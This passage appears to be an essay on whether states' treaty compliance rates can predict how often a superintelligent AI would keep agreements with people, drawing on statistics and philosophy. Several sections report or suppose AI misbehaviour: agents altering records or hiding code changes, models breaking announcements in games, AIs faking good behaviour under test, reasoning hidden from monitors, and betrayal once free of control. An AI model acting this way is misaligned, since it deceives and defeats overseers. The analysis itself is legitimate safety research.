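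Other work at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which some methods carried over and others didn't. In a follow-up after results on the blackmail tests had improved, Anthropic looked for new failures and found agents in simulated workplaces that altered records or hid a change to code.

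Better test results could justify more confidence, but they would have to be very good for a promise to make many payments. If an AI passed a thousand independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, it would have a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one of a hundred payments. Even this calculation assumes that the payments resemble the tests.

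### Promises in games

Experiments on promises have produced worse results than the ethical dilemmas. Shi and colleagues found that nine language models broke an average of 56.6 per cent of their announcements in one-shot games, with individual models ranging from 29.4 to 68.2 per cent. If kept announcements count as compliance, the models' rates run from about 32 to 71 per cent. That is within the range of the alliance studies, but the similarity means little because the two kinds of test measure such different things.

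In one of the games, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally. If three players have all announced that they will contribute everything, each can expect 7.5 tokens. A player who secretly contributes nothing gets 10, and the other two get 5 each. The experimenters instructed each model to maximise its final payout, so a model that broke its announcement was following its instructions. A model that kept its word would have had to put an announcement someone else had chosen for it above that goal.

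Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. They may be right, but people often feel less bound by a promise someone else made in their name, and models trained on human writing might likewise break assigned promises more readily than their own.

The models took 72.9 per cent of the opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement when doing so did not harm the group, and 38.4 per cent when it did. The difference could reflect some concern for others, but it could also come from the games, since several offered only one of the two kinds of opportunity.

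These results give no sign that more capable models do what they announce more often. The experiment included three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, and in both families the smallest model broke the fewest announcements. The smaller Qwen3 model broke 29.4 per cent and the larger one 56.6 per cent. Smaller models may be worse at identifying when a breach would benefit them. If so, greater ability removes some mistakes that lead to breaches, but it also makes models less likely to miss a breach that would benefit them.

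Repeating the game did not solve the problem. In the ten-round experiment, Shi and colleagues found that where models broke their word most often, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. The models also interpreted an announcement differently, which led to unequal payoffs in the first round, and the inequality lasted through all ten.

### Tests that people can still stop

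All of these experiments involve AIs that people can retrain or switch off, so even an AI that would later betray them has a reason to behave well now. Such an AI may also suspect that any chance to misbehave is a test. Forethought relies on this suspicion to restrain early AIs, but the suspicion also makes their good behaviour weaker evidence that they would keep agreements later.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be honest, and always keep its word, or treacherous, and betray people once it is free. If a treacherous AI behaves well in 99 of every 100 tests because it fears a trap, passing one test raises the chance that the AI is honest from 50 per cent to only 50.25 per cent. Passing a hundred independent tests would raise it to about 73 per cent. If a treacherous AI could reliably tell a test from a real opportunity, passing any number of tests would not raise the chance that the AI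 is honest.

Reading models' written reasoning can partly get around this, but Lindsey warns that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. These methods would help with selection and training if they worked on an AI far more capable than the people using them.

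Good behaviour now also does not guarantee good behaviour later, even if no AI is pretending. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. He would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection to what a typical human would want, but he is very worried about future models. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Kutasov and colleagues' tests of fictional dilemmas, but they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem and do not know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

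Many present AI systems don't keep their word, which refutes the claim that AIs do so by nature. Studying these systems can also show which training methods transfer to new situations. But it cannot show how often an AI keeps a promise when nobody can correct it, and a lower bound requires that rate.

### New reasons to breach

Premise 5 is hard to defend for an AI that wants more resources. A state that abandons its ally may save its army, but it still has to deal with other states afterwards. A superintelligent AI that broke its promise might gain permanent control of everything people still had. Few governments have stood to gain so much by breaking a treaty, so an AI might comply less often than governments do even if it had a stronger sense of honour than most of them.

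An honourable AI could have a different reason to breach an agreement, because it might not consider itself bound. Most people would not feel obliged to keep a promise made at gunpoint, and keeping such promises would encourage more threats. International law likewise treats a treaty as void if one state obtained it by unlawfully threatening another with force. This affects only some treaties, but an AI would make its promise while people could still switch it off, so it might regard that promise as coerced.

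The essay on honourable AI addresses this worry. In its plan, people make the offer to a copy of the AI and may delete the copy if it refuses. Some minds that would never ordinarily lie might think this entitled them to say yes without meaning it. The essay expresses the hope that half the universe would seem a fair offer, and suggests that people could let a copy that refused live out its life, perhaps in a community of its own kind. A government could similarly promise not to punish an AI that turned down the deal. It would then have to offer better terms, because an AI with a comfortable alternative has less reason to promise anything.

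## Whether the rates give no informative prior

The arguments for an upper and a lower bound both depend on what the AI wants, which the treaty record doesn't show. A sceptic goes further and says the record shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how often the AI would keep agreements. On this view, someone who thought every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before reading the alliance studies should still think so afterwards.

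The sceptic argues that a superintelligent AI is far outside the range of cases anyone has counted, that some of its differences from states would raise its compliance and others would lower it, all by unknown amounts, and that other historical comparisons seem about as apt but suggest different answers.

The opposing differences alone are consistent with an AI compliance rate anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, because nobody knows how many of the promises kept by states an AI would break, or how many of those broken by states it would keep.

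### Outside the range of the data

King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, examine what happens when political scientists use data on countries to answer questions about situations unlike any in the data. If a statistical model implies that each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income, it also implies that fifty extra years add $50,000. No one has spent fifty extra years at school, so there are no data to check the second figure against.

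Interpolation is safer than extrapolation. Suppose researchers know how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. The figure for two disasters is probably within or close to the range between those amounts. The figure for four is much less certain, because a single bend in the curve could change it a great deal.

An invented example shows how this could affect treaties. Suppose states keep 75 per cent of their promises to partners of equal strength and 65 per cent of their promises to partners a tenth as strong. One forecaster assumes that compliance falls by 10 percentage points each time the power gap grows tenfold. Another assumes that each tenfold increase lowers compliance by half as much as the one before. Their curves stay within about a point of each other between equality and ten to one, where the data lie. At a million to one, the first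 forecaster predicts 15 per cent compliance and the second predicts 55 per cent.

The usual statistical checks don't reveal this problem. A confidence interval assumes that the model is correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which model to use. In a companion paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng prove that the farther a case lies from the data, the more conclusions about it can depend on the model. The proof assumes little more than that the true relationship is continuous, so it covers almost any model a political scientist would use. When they reanalysed a prominent study of United Nations peacebuilding, they found that the data couldn't support its central conclusion, because it concerned cases too far from those observed.

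The AI is further from the alliance data than any of their examples. Humans ran every state in that data, so a forecaster doesn't even have a trend across different kinds of decision-maker to extend to the AI.

A superintelligent AI is so unlike the states in the data that the data can't establish that their compliance rate is right for the AI, though it may be. A good theory can justify predictions about cases very different from those observed. Engineers planned Voyager 2's path past Neptune before any spacecraft had been there, because they could rely on the theory of gravity. Nobody has a theory of promise-keeping that works nearly as well, even for states.

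King and Zeng think a better model doesn't help in such cases without better data, better theory or a different question. The government could, for example, ask how often an AI would keep an agreement while it was about as powerful as a state. The treaty record would be closer to that case, though that isn't the case that worries the government most.

### Other classes and other answers

People have also compared a superintelligent AI with classes other than states, and each of these resembles the human–AI agreement in some way that states in general do not.

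| Class | What it shares with a human–AI agreement | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| States in general | Formal promises, with no authority above the parties | A gap nearly as large; strong states also have other strong states to fear |
| Colonial powers and indigenous peoples | A wide capability gap, and treaties that the weaker side could not enforce | A weaker side that made the stronger one and could have prevented its rise |
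| Rulers and the backers who raised them | Help given first, in return for a reward once the other side has power | A ruler who no longer needs any supporters |
| Firms and customers | Payment first and performance later, often by the more capable party | A party beyond the reach of courts and competitors |
| Humans and animals | A very wide gap in intelligence | Any agreement that the weaker side could understand or make |

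These classes support different predictions. Firms that want to stay in business mostly deliver what customers have paid for, while colonial powers broke many of their treaties. Humans and animals have no compliance rate, because animals don't negotiate. Someone who cites that class is making a claim about how the strong treat the weak, which could be right but isn't about whether they keep promises.

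The outcomes also differ within a class. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a set of informal notes by a non-historian, compares British conduct in New Zealand and Australia. In New Zealand, the Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, though the chiefs ceded much more sovereignty in the English version than in the Māori one. The Māori still lost the vast majority of their land, but they kept more land and legal recognition than Aboriginal Australians, whose country the British treated as belonging to nobody.

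The notes attribute this partly to the Māori's firearms and fortifications, which showed that fighting them would bring heavy losses, and to their value as trading partners. The British also settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when a humanitarian movement had made the treatment of Aboriginal Australians an embarrassment. If the notes are right about the weapons and trade, a smaller capability gap helped the Māori, and a forecaster could not apply their experience to people who had lost both advantages. If the humanitarian movement mattered more, a forecaster would need to ask about the AI's values.

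The Tlaxcala, who allied with Cortés against the Aztecs, received some tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on risks from superintelligence written with extensive help from AI, gives a less encouraging case. In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help defeat the rebels who had taken Beijing. The Manchus then took the capital and ruled China themselves.

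Neither source counts how often the stronger side kept its word. The essay's purpose is to show that worries about superintelligence follow familiar patterns of harm, so it collects cases in which the harm occurred. These cases can make the possibility vivid, but their failure rate is close to 100 per cent because of how they were selected.

We can't conclude that all five comparisons are equally good. The customer's position depends so heavily on courts and competitors that it has little bearing on an AI that faces neither. The colonial cases are closer to the AI case in the balance of power, and the backers' cases are closer in which side performs first. But preferring one of these classes requires a view about what determines whether an agreement is kept, such as power or gratitude, and that view can't come from the rates.

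### Why discarding the rates is not neutral

The main objection to the sceptic is that the government still has to sign or refuse. Like the buyer of the used car, it should go ahead only if the chance of success is above some threshold. A government that refuses is acting as if the chance were below that threshold, even if it has not written down a number. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains.

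If the government discards a weak reference class, it also falls back on its earlier beliefs, which may not be neutral. Even a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1, gives different results depending on which probability it is applied to. Suppose the AI owes ten payments and makes each one with the same unknown probability, independently of the others. A uniform prior on that probability implies a 50 per cent chance that the AI makes the first payment and a 9 per cent chance that it makes all ten. If the uniform prior is instead on the chance of making all ten, that chance is 50 per cent and the chance of making the first payment is about 91 per cent.

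Both people claim to know nothing about the AI, yet they would accept very different deals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a similar general argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler, that spreading probability evenly over a quantity spreads it unevenly over its inverse, even though knowing one is as good as knowing the other. The sceptic who rejects the 75 per cent and falls back on 50 has therefore replaced a weakly justified number with one that depends on a choice of units.

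### A range instead of a single number

The sceptic can reply that it was a mistake to demand a single number. The encyclopedia compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with one that has never been tossed. A person might give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but has much more evidence in the first. Imprecise probability represents belief by a set of probability functions. These all give heads a probability of 0.5 for the tossed coin, but may give it anything from 0 to 1 for the untossed one.

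On this view, a wide range can be the correct response to poor evidence, and a cleverer forecaster with the same evidence would have no reason to narrow it. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. The philosopher James M. Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

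Elga disagrees, because he thinks there is no good account of how a person with imprecise beliefs should act. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10 to 80 per cent, and a bookmaker offers two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The first bet's expected value runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and the second's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10, so it seems permissible to refuse each bet. But anyone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5, since one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10 whether or not it rains.

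A rule could forbid refusing both bets by telling people to act on the midpoint of their range, here 45 per cent. Elga replies that it would be odd for evidence too vague to justify an exact probability to justify exact betting odds. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they defend rules that permit refusing both bets, while other philosophers have proposed a rule that forbids it, and Elga later acknowledged that such a rule is possible.

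The objection seems less serious for the government than for someone facing a bookmaker. No opposite bet would make up for a breach of a single agreement with an AI, so refusing the agreement doesn't forgo a certain gain. The government should still consider related decisions together, because it might refuse both to make a deal and to pay for better monitoring of AIs when accepting both would have been better.

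A range can also be so wide that its owner can't learn. Let p be the probability that an AI is honest, and suppose some new evidence is ten times as likely if it is honest as if it isn't. The new probability is

10p / (10p + 1 − p).

If p runs from 0 to 1, the new range also runs from 0 to 1, because no evidence moves a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the values between them still fill the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. If p instead runs from 0.05 to 0.95, the evidence narrows the range to about 0.34 to 0.99.

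Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* treats belief inertia as a widespread problem for imprecise views, while Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it. The example suggests at least that the sceptic should not use the full range from 0 to 1. That range would protect the forecaster from misleading treaty data, but it would also make good evidence about an AI's motives useless.

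### Discounting the treaty data

Statisticians who don't fully trust old data can still give them partial weight. One method, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data (the probability of observing them, given some value of the unknown rate) to a power a between 0 and 1. The old data count as much as new data when a = 1 and are ignored when a = 0.

For kept and broken promises, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose states kept k of n promises, and the forecaster began with an even spread from 0 to 1. The estimated chance that the AI will keep a promise on one test is then

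(1 + ak) / (2 + an).

If a record of 75 kept promises in 100 is given full weight, the estimate is 76/102, or 0.745. A weight of 4 per cent reduces the record to the equivalent of three kept promises and one broken one, and the estimate falls to 4/6, or 0.67. The last column of the table uses 14 kept promises in 100, close to the rate for defence pacts after 1945.

| Weight of the treaty data | Estimate from 75 kept in 100 | 95% interval | Estimate from 14 kept in 100 |
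|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.745 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.15 |
| 4% | 0.67 | 0.28–0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.025–0.975 | 0.50 |

The interval at 4 per cent weight covers most of the possible values, so a forecaster who reported only the 0.67 would make the record seem much more informative than it is at that weight.

The choice of study matters even when the rates are given little weight. At full weight, the estimates from the high and low rates differ by about 0.60. At 4 per cent weight, the gap is still about 0.41, because four cases are enough to shift an initial belief based on none.

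The method also cannot account for the direction in which an AI differs from states. With 75 kept promises in 100, the estimate stays between 0.5 and 0.745 whatever the weight. Someone who thinks states comply mainly because they fear retaliation, and that the AI would have nothing to fear, should expect a much lower figure. Discounting treats the treaty data as weak evidence about the AI, so it does not address the objection that they may be misleading.

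### Mixing two explanations

Another method asks how likely it is that the AI's conduct will be governed by what governs states. Call this chance w. Let r be the rate at which states keep their promises, and let u be the chance that the AI keeps its promise if something else governs its conduct. The overall probability is

q = wr + (1 − w)u.

With w = 0.2 and r = 0.75, the first term is 0.15. If nobody knows anything about u, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.95.

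| Chance w that what governs states governs the AI | Range of probabilities if r = 0.75 | Change if r falls from 0.75 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04–0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.15–0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.375–0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.675–0.775 | 0.225 |

At w = 0.2, replacing a state rate of 0.75 with 0.50 lowers any estimate by 0.05, and replacing it with 0.14 lowers the estimate by about 0.12. Different views about u can change the estimate by as much as 0.8. Even if political scientists settled every dispute about how to count alliances, two people who disagreed about the AI's motives would still disagree almost as much.

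Pessimists are an exception. If a forecaster accepts MIRI's account of an AI's motives and sets u at 0.02, the estimate is about 0.17, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the AI behaves like a state. If r then falls to 0.50, the estimate falls to about 0.12. The change is still only 0.05, but that is almost a third of the original estimate.

The range from 0.15 to 0.95 is enough to settle some decisions. If the government would lose only a tenth as much from a breach as it would gain from compliance, it should sign, because signing is worthwhile when the probability of compliance is above about 9 per cent. It should refuse if it would lose 99 times as much as it would gain, because the probability would then have to be above 99 per cent. Many realistic decisions would have thresholds within the range, and for these the government needs either a rule for acting on a range or some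 evidence about u.

The 0.15 depends on setting w at exactly 0.2, so the treaty record does not establish it as a lower bound. For someone who thinks w could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the range is again 0 to 1.

### Who supplies the weight

In both methods, the forecaster has to choose the weight (a in one, w in the other), because the treaty data contain no AIs and so can't provide it. Suppose researchers find that states kept 75 of 100 promises. This finding is equally likely whether or not AIs resemble states, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change w, and neither would a count of 10,000 promises.

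Medical statisticians are better able to use new data to decide how much weight earlier evidence should get. *From priors to performance* (2026) reviews methods for combining a new clinical trial with earlier ones. One method, similar to the mixture above, combines a prior based on the earlier trials with a vague prior and adjusts the weight on each as results from new patients come in. If the new patients respond very differently from the earlier ones, the earlier trials lose influence.

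Choosing a weight is difficult even with new data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) examines a version of the power prior that treats the weight as unknown. In this version, the weight does not approach 1 even when both data sets are large and agree. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes the choice of weight as an open question since statisticians introduced the method. It derives the weight that gives the best predictions, which is 1 when the old data are fully compatible with the new.

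For a human–AI agreement, the new data would be the AI's own payments, but early payments would give little information about the weight w, because even a treacherous AI would make them. Evidence from present AI systems has the same weakness. The estimate of w must therefore come mostly from an argument about how the AI works, and anyone who wants to use the treaty rate should have to make that argument.

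*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance, expects companies to justify their priors, especially when they borrow information from outside the trial. A forecaster who applies a 75 per cent treaty compliance rate to an AI is also borrowing outside information, but states differ from an AI much more than one group of patients differs from another.

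### Carrying over causes instead of the rate

Another difficulty with the mixture is that the same causes can produce different rates in different circumstances. If fear of retaliation drives compliance for both states and the AI, but the AI has nobody to fear, the AI would comply less often than states even if w were 1. The difference could be large, because a capability gap can have threshold effects. It might therefore be better to find out why states comply and use that, rather than their compliance rate, to predict what the AI would do.

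Computer scientists and statisticians call this problem transportability. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) begins with the example of applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can estimate its average effect in New York without repeating the trial, by weighting the Los Angeles effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

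A treaty version might divide tests by whether a breach would bring serious retaliation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that states keep 85 per cent of promises when it would and 35 per cent when it would not, and that they face the threat in 80 per cent of tests. The overall rate is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75.

The estimate for an AI that never faces serious retaliation is 35 per cent. This uses the treaty data while correcting for the most obvious difference between states and such an AI, which neither weighting method does.

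The correction assumes that an AI with nothing to fear would behave like a state with nothing to fear. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by drawing a causal diagram and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. Someone who has no idea why a superintelligent AI would keep a promise has to mark every mechanism, and then the compliance rates of states cannot inform a prediction about the AI.

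A measured variable may also only stand in for the real cause. In another of their examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Age changes the treatment's effect; language skills don't, but they vary with age. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with equal skills will differ in age and may respond differently. Major-power status may be a similar stand-in, if major powers broke more promises because they had less to lose, as Leeds thought. An AI more powerful than any of them might also count as a major power but have far less to lose, so their rate would not apply to it.

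Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes several ways in which populations can differ. A causal factor may be present in different amounts, as when schools in one country have better teachers. The same factor may also have a different effect. Extra lessons might help pupils in one place but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Or the causal path may be missing. An AI might differ from a state in all three ways. It might face less retaliation, care less about the same retaliation, and have no voters to punish it for breaking a promise. Reweighting corrects only for the first kind of difference.

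Correcting for the other differences between states and the AI would require studying the AI directly. This leads to what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle, in which applying findings from one population to another may require knowing so much about the second that the findings from the first become unnecessary. Researchers would have to understand how the AI decides whether to keep its word before they could confirm that the prospect of punishment influences it as it influences states, and that no other motive interferes. They could then predict its conduct without treaty compliance rates.

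The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed solving this problem by comparing only the stages of a mechanism closest to the outcome, through which every effect has to pass. His example is a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in some animals and was suspected of causing it in humans. Khosrowi thinks this approach can help explain an effect that researchers have already observed, but is unlikely to help predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. Doctors had already seen liver cancer in people exposed to the toxin, whereas nobody has seen whether a superintelligent AI keeps its agreements once people can't enforce them.

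Partial knowledge of the causes might still narrow the range. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops methods for bounding a quantity in a new population when the data can't fix its exact value. In one example, prediction rules are tested in two populations and then used in a third. One rule is wrong in 1 and 4 per cent of cases in the first two populations but in 49 per cent in the third, because it relies on a relationship that changes. Another is wrong in 3 and 5 per cent of cases and then in 4 per cent, because the mechanism it relies on stays the same. Nobody could have known from the first two populations' error rates alone that the rule with the best record there would do worst in the third.

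*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls an average partially transportable when information from elsewhere confines it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. Suppose researchers established that the AI would still face serious retaliation in a tenth of its tests, and that in those tests it would keep 85 per cent of its promises, as states do. If they knew nothing about the other tests, its overall rate of keeping promises could be anywhere from 8.5 to 98.5 per cent.

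That interval is formally informative but of little use to a government deciding whether to sign. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that more data from the original populations can't remove this kind of uncertainty. Counting another thousand treaties would make the 85 per cent estimate more precise but leave the interval 90 points wide. To narrow it, researchers would have to learn what the AI does in the nine tests out of ten in which it has nothing to fear.
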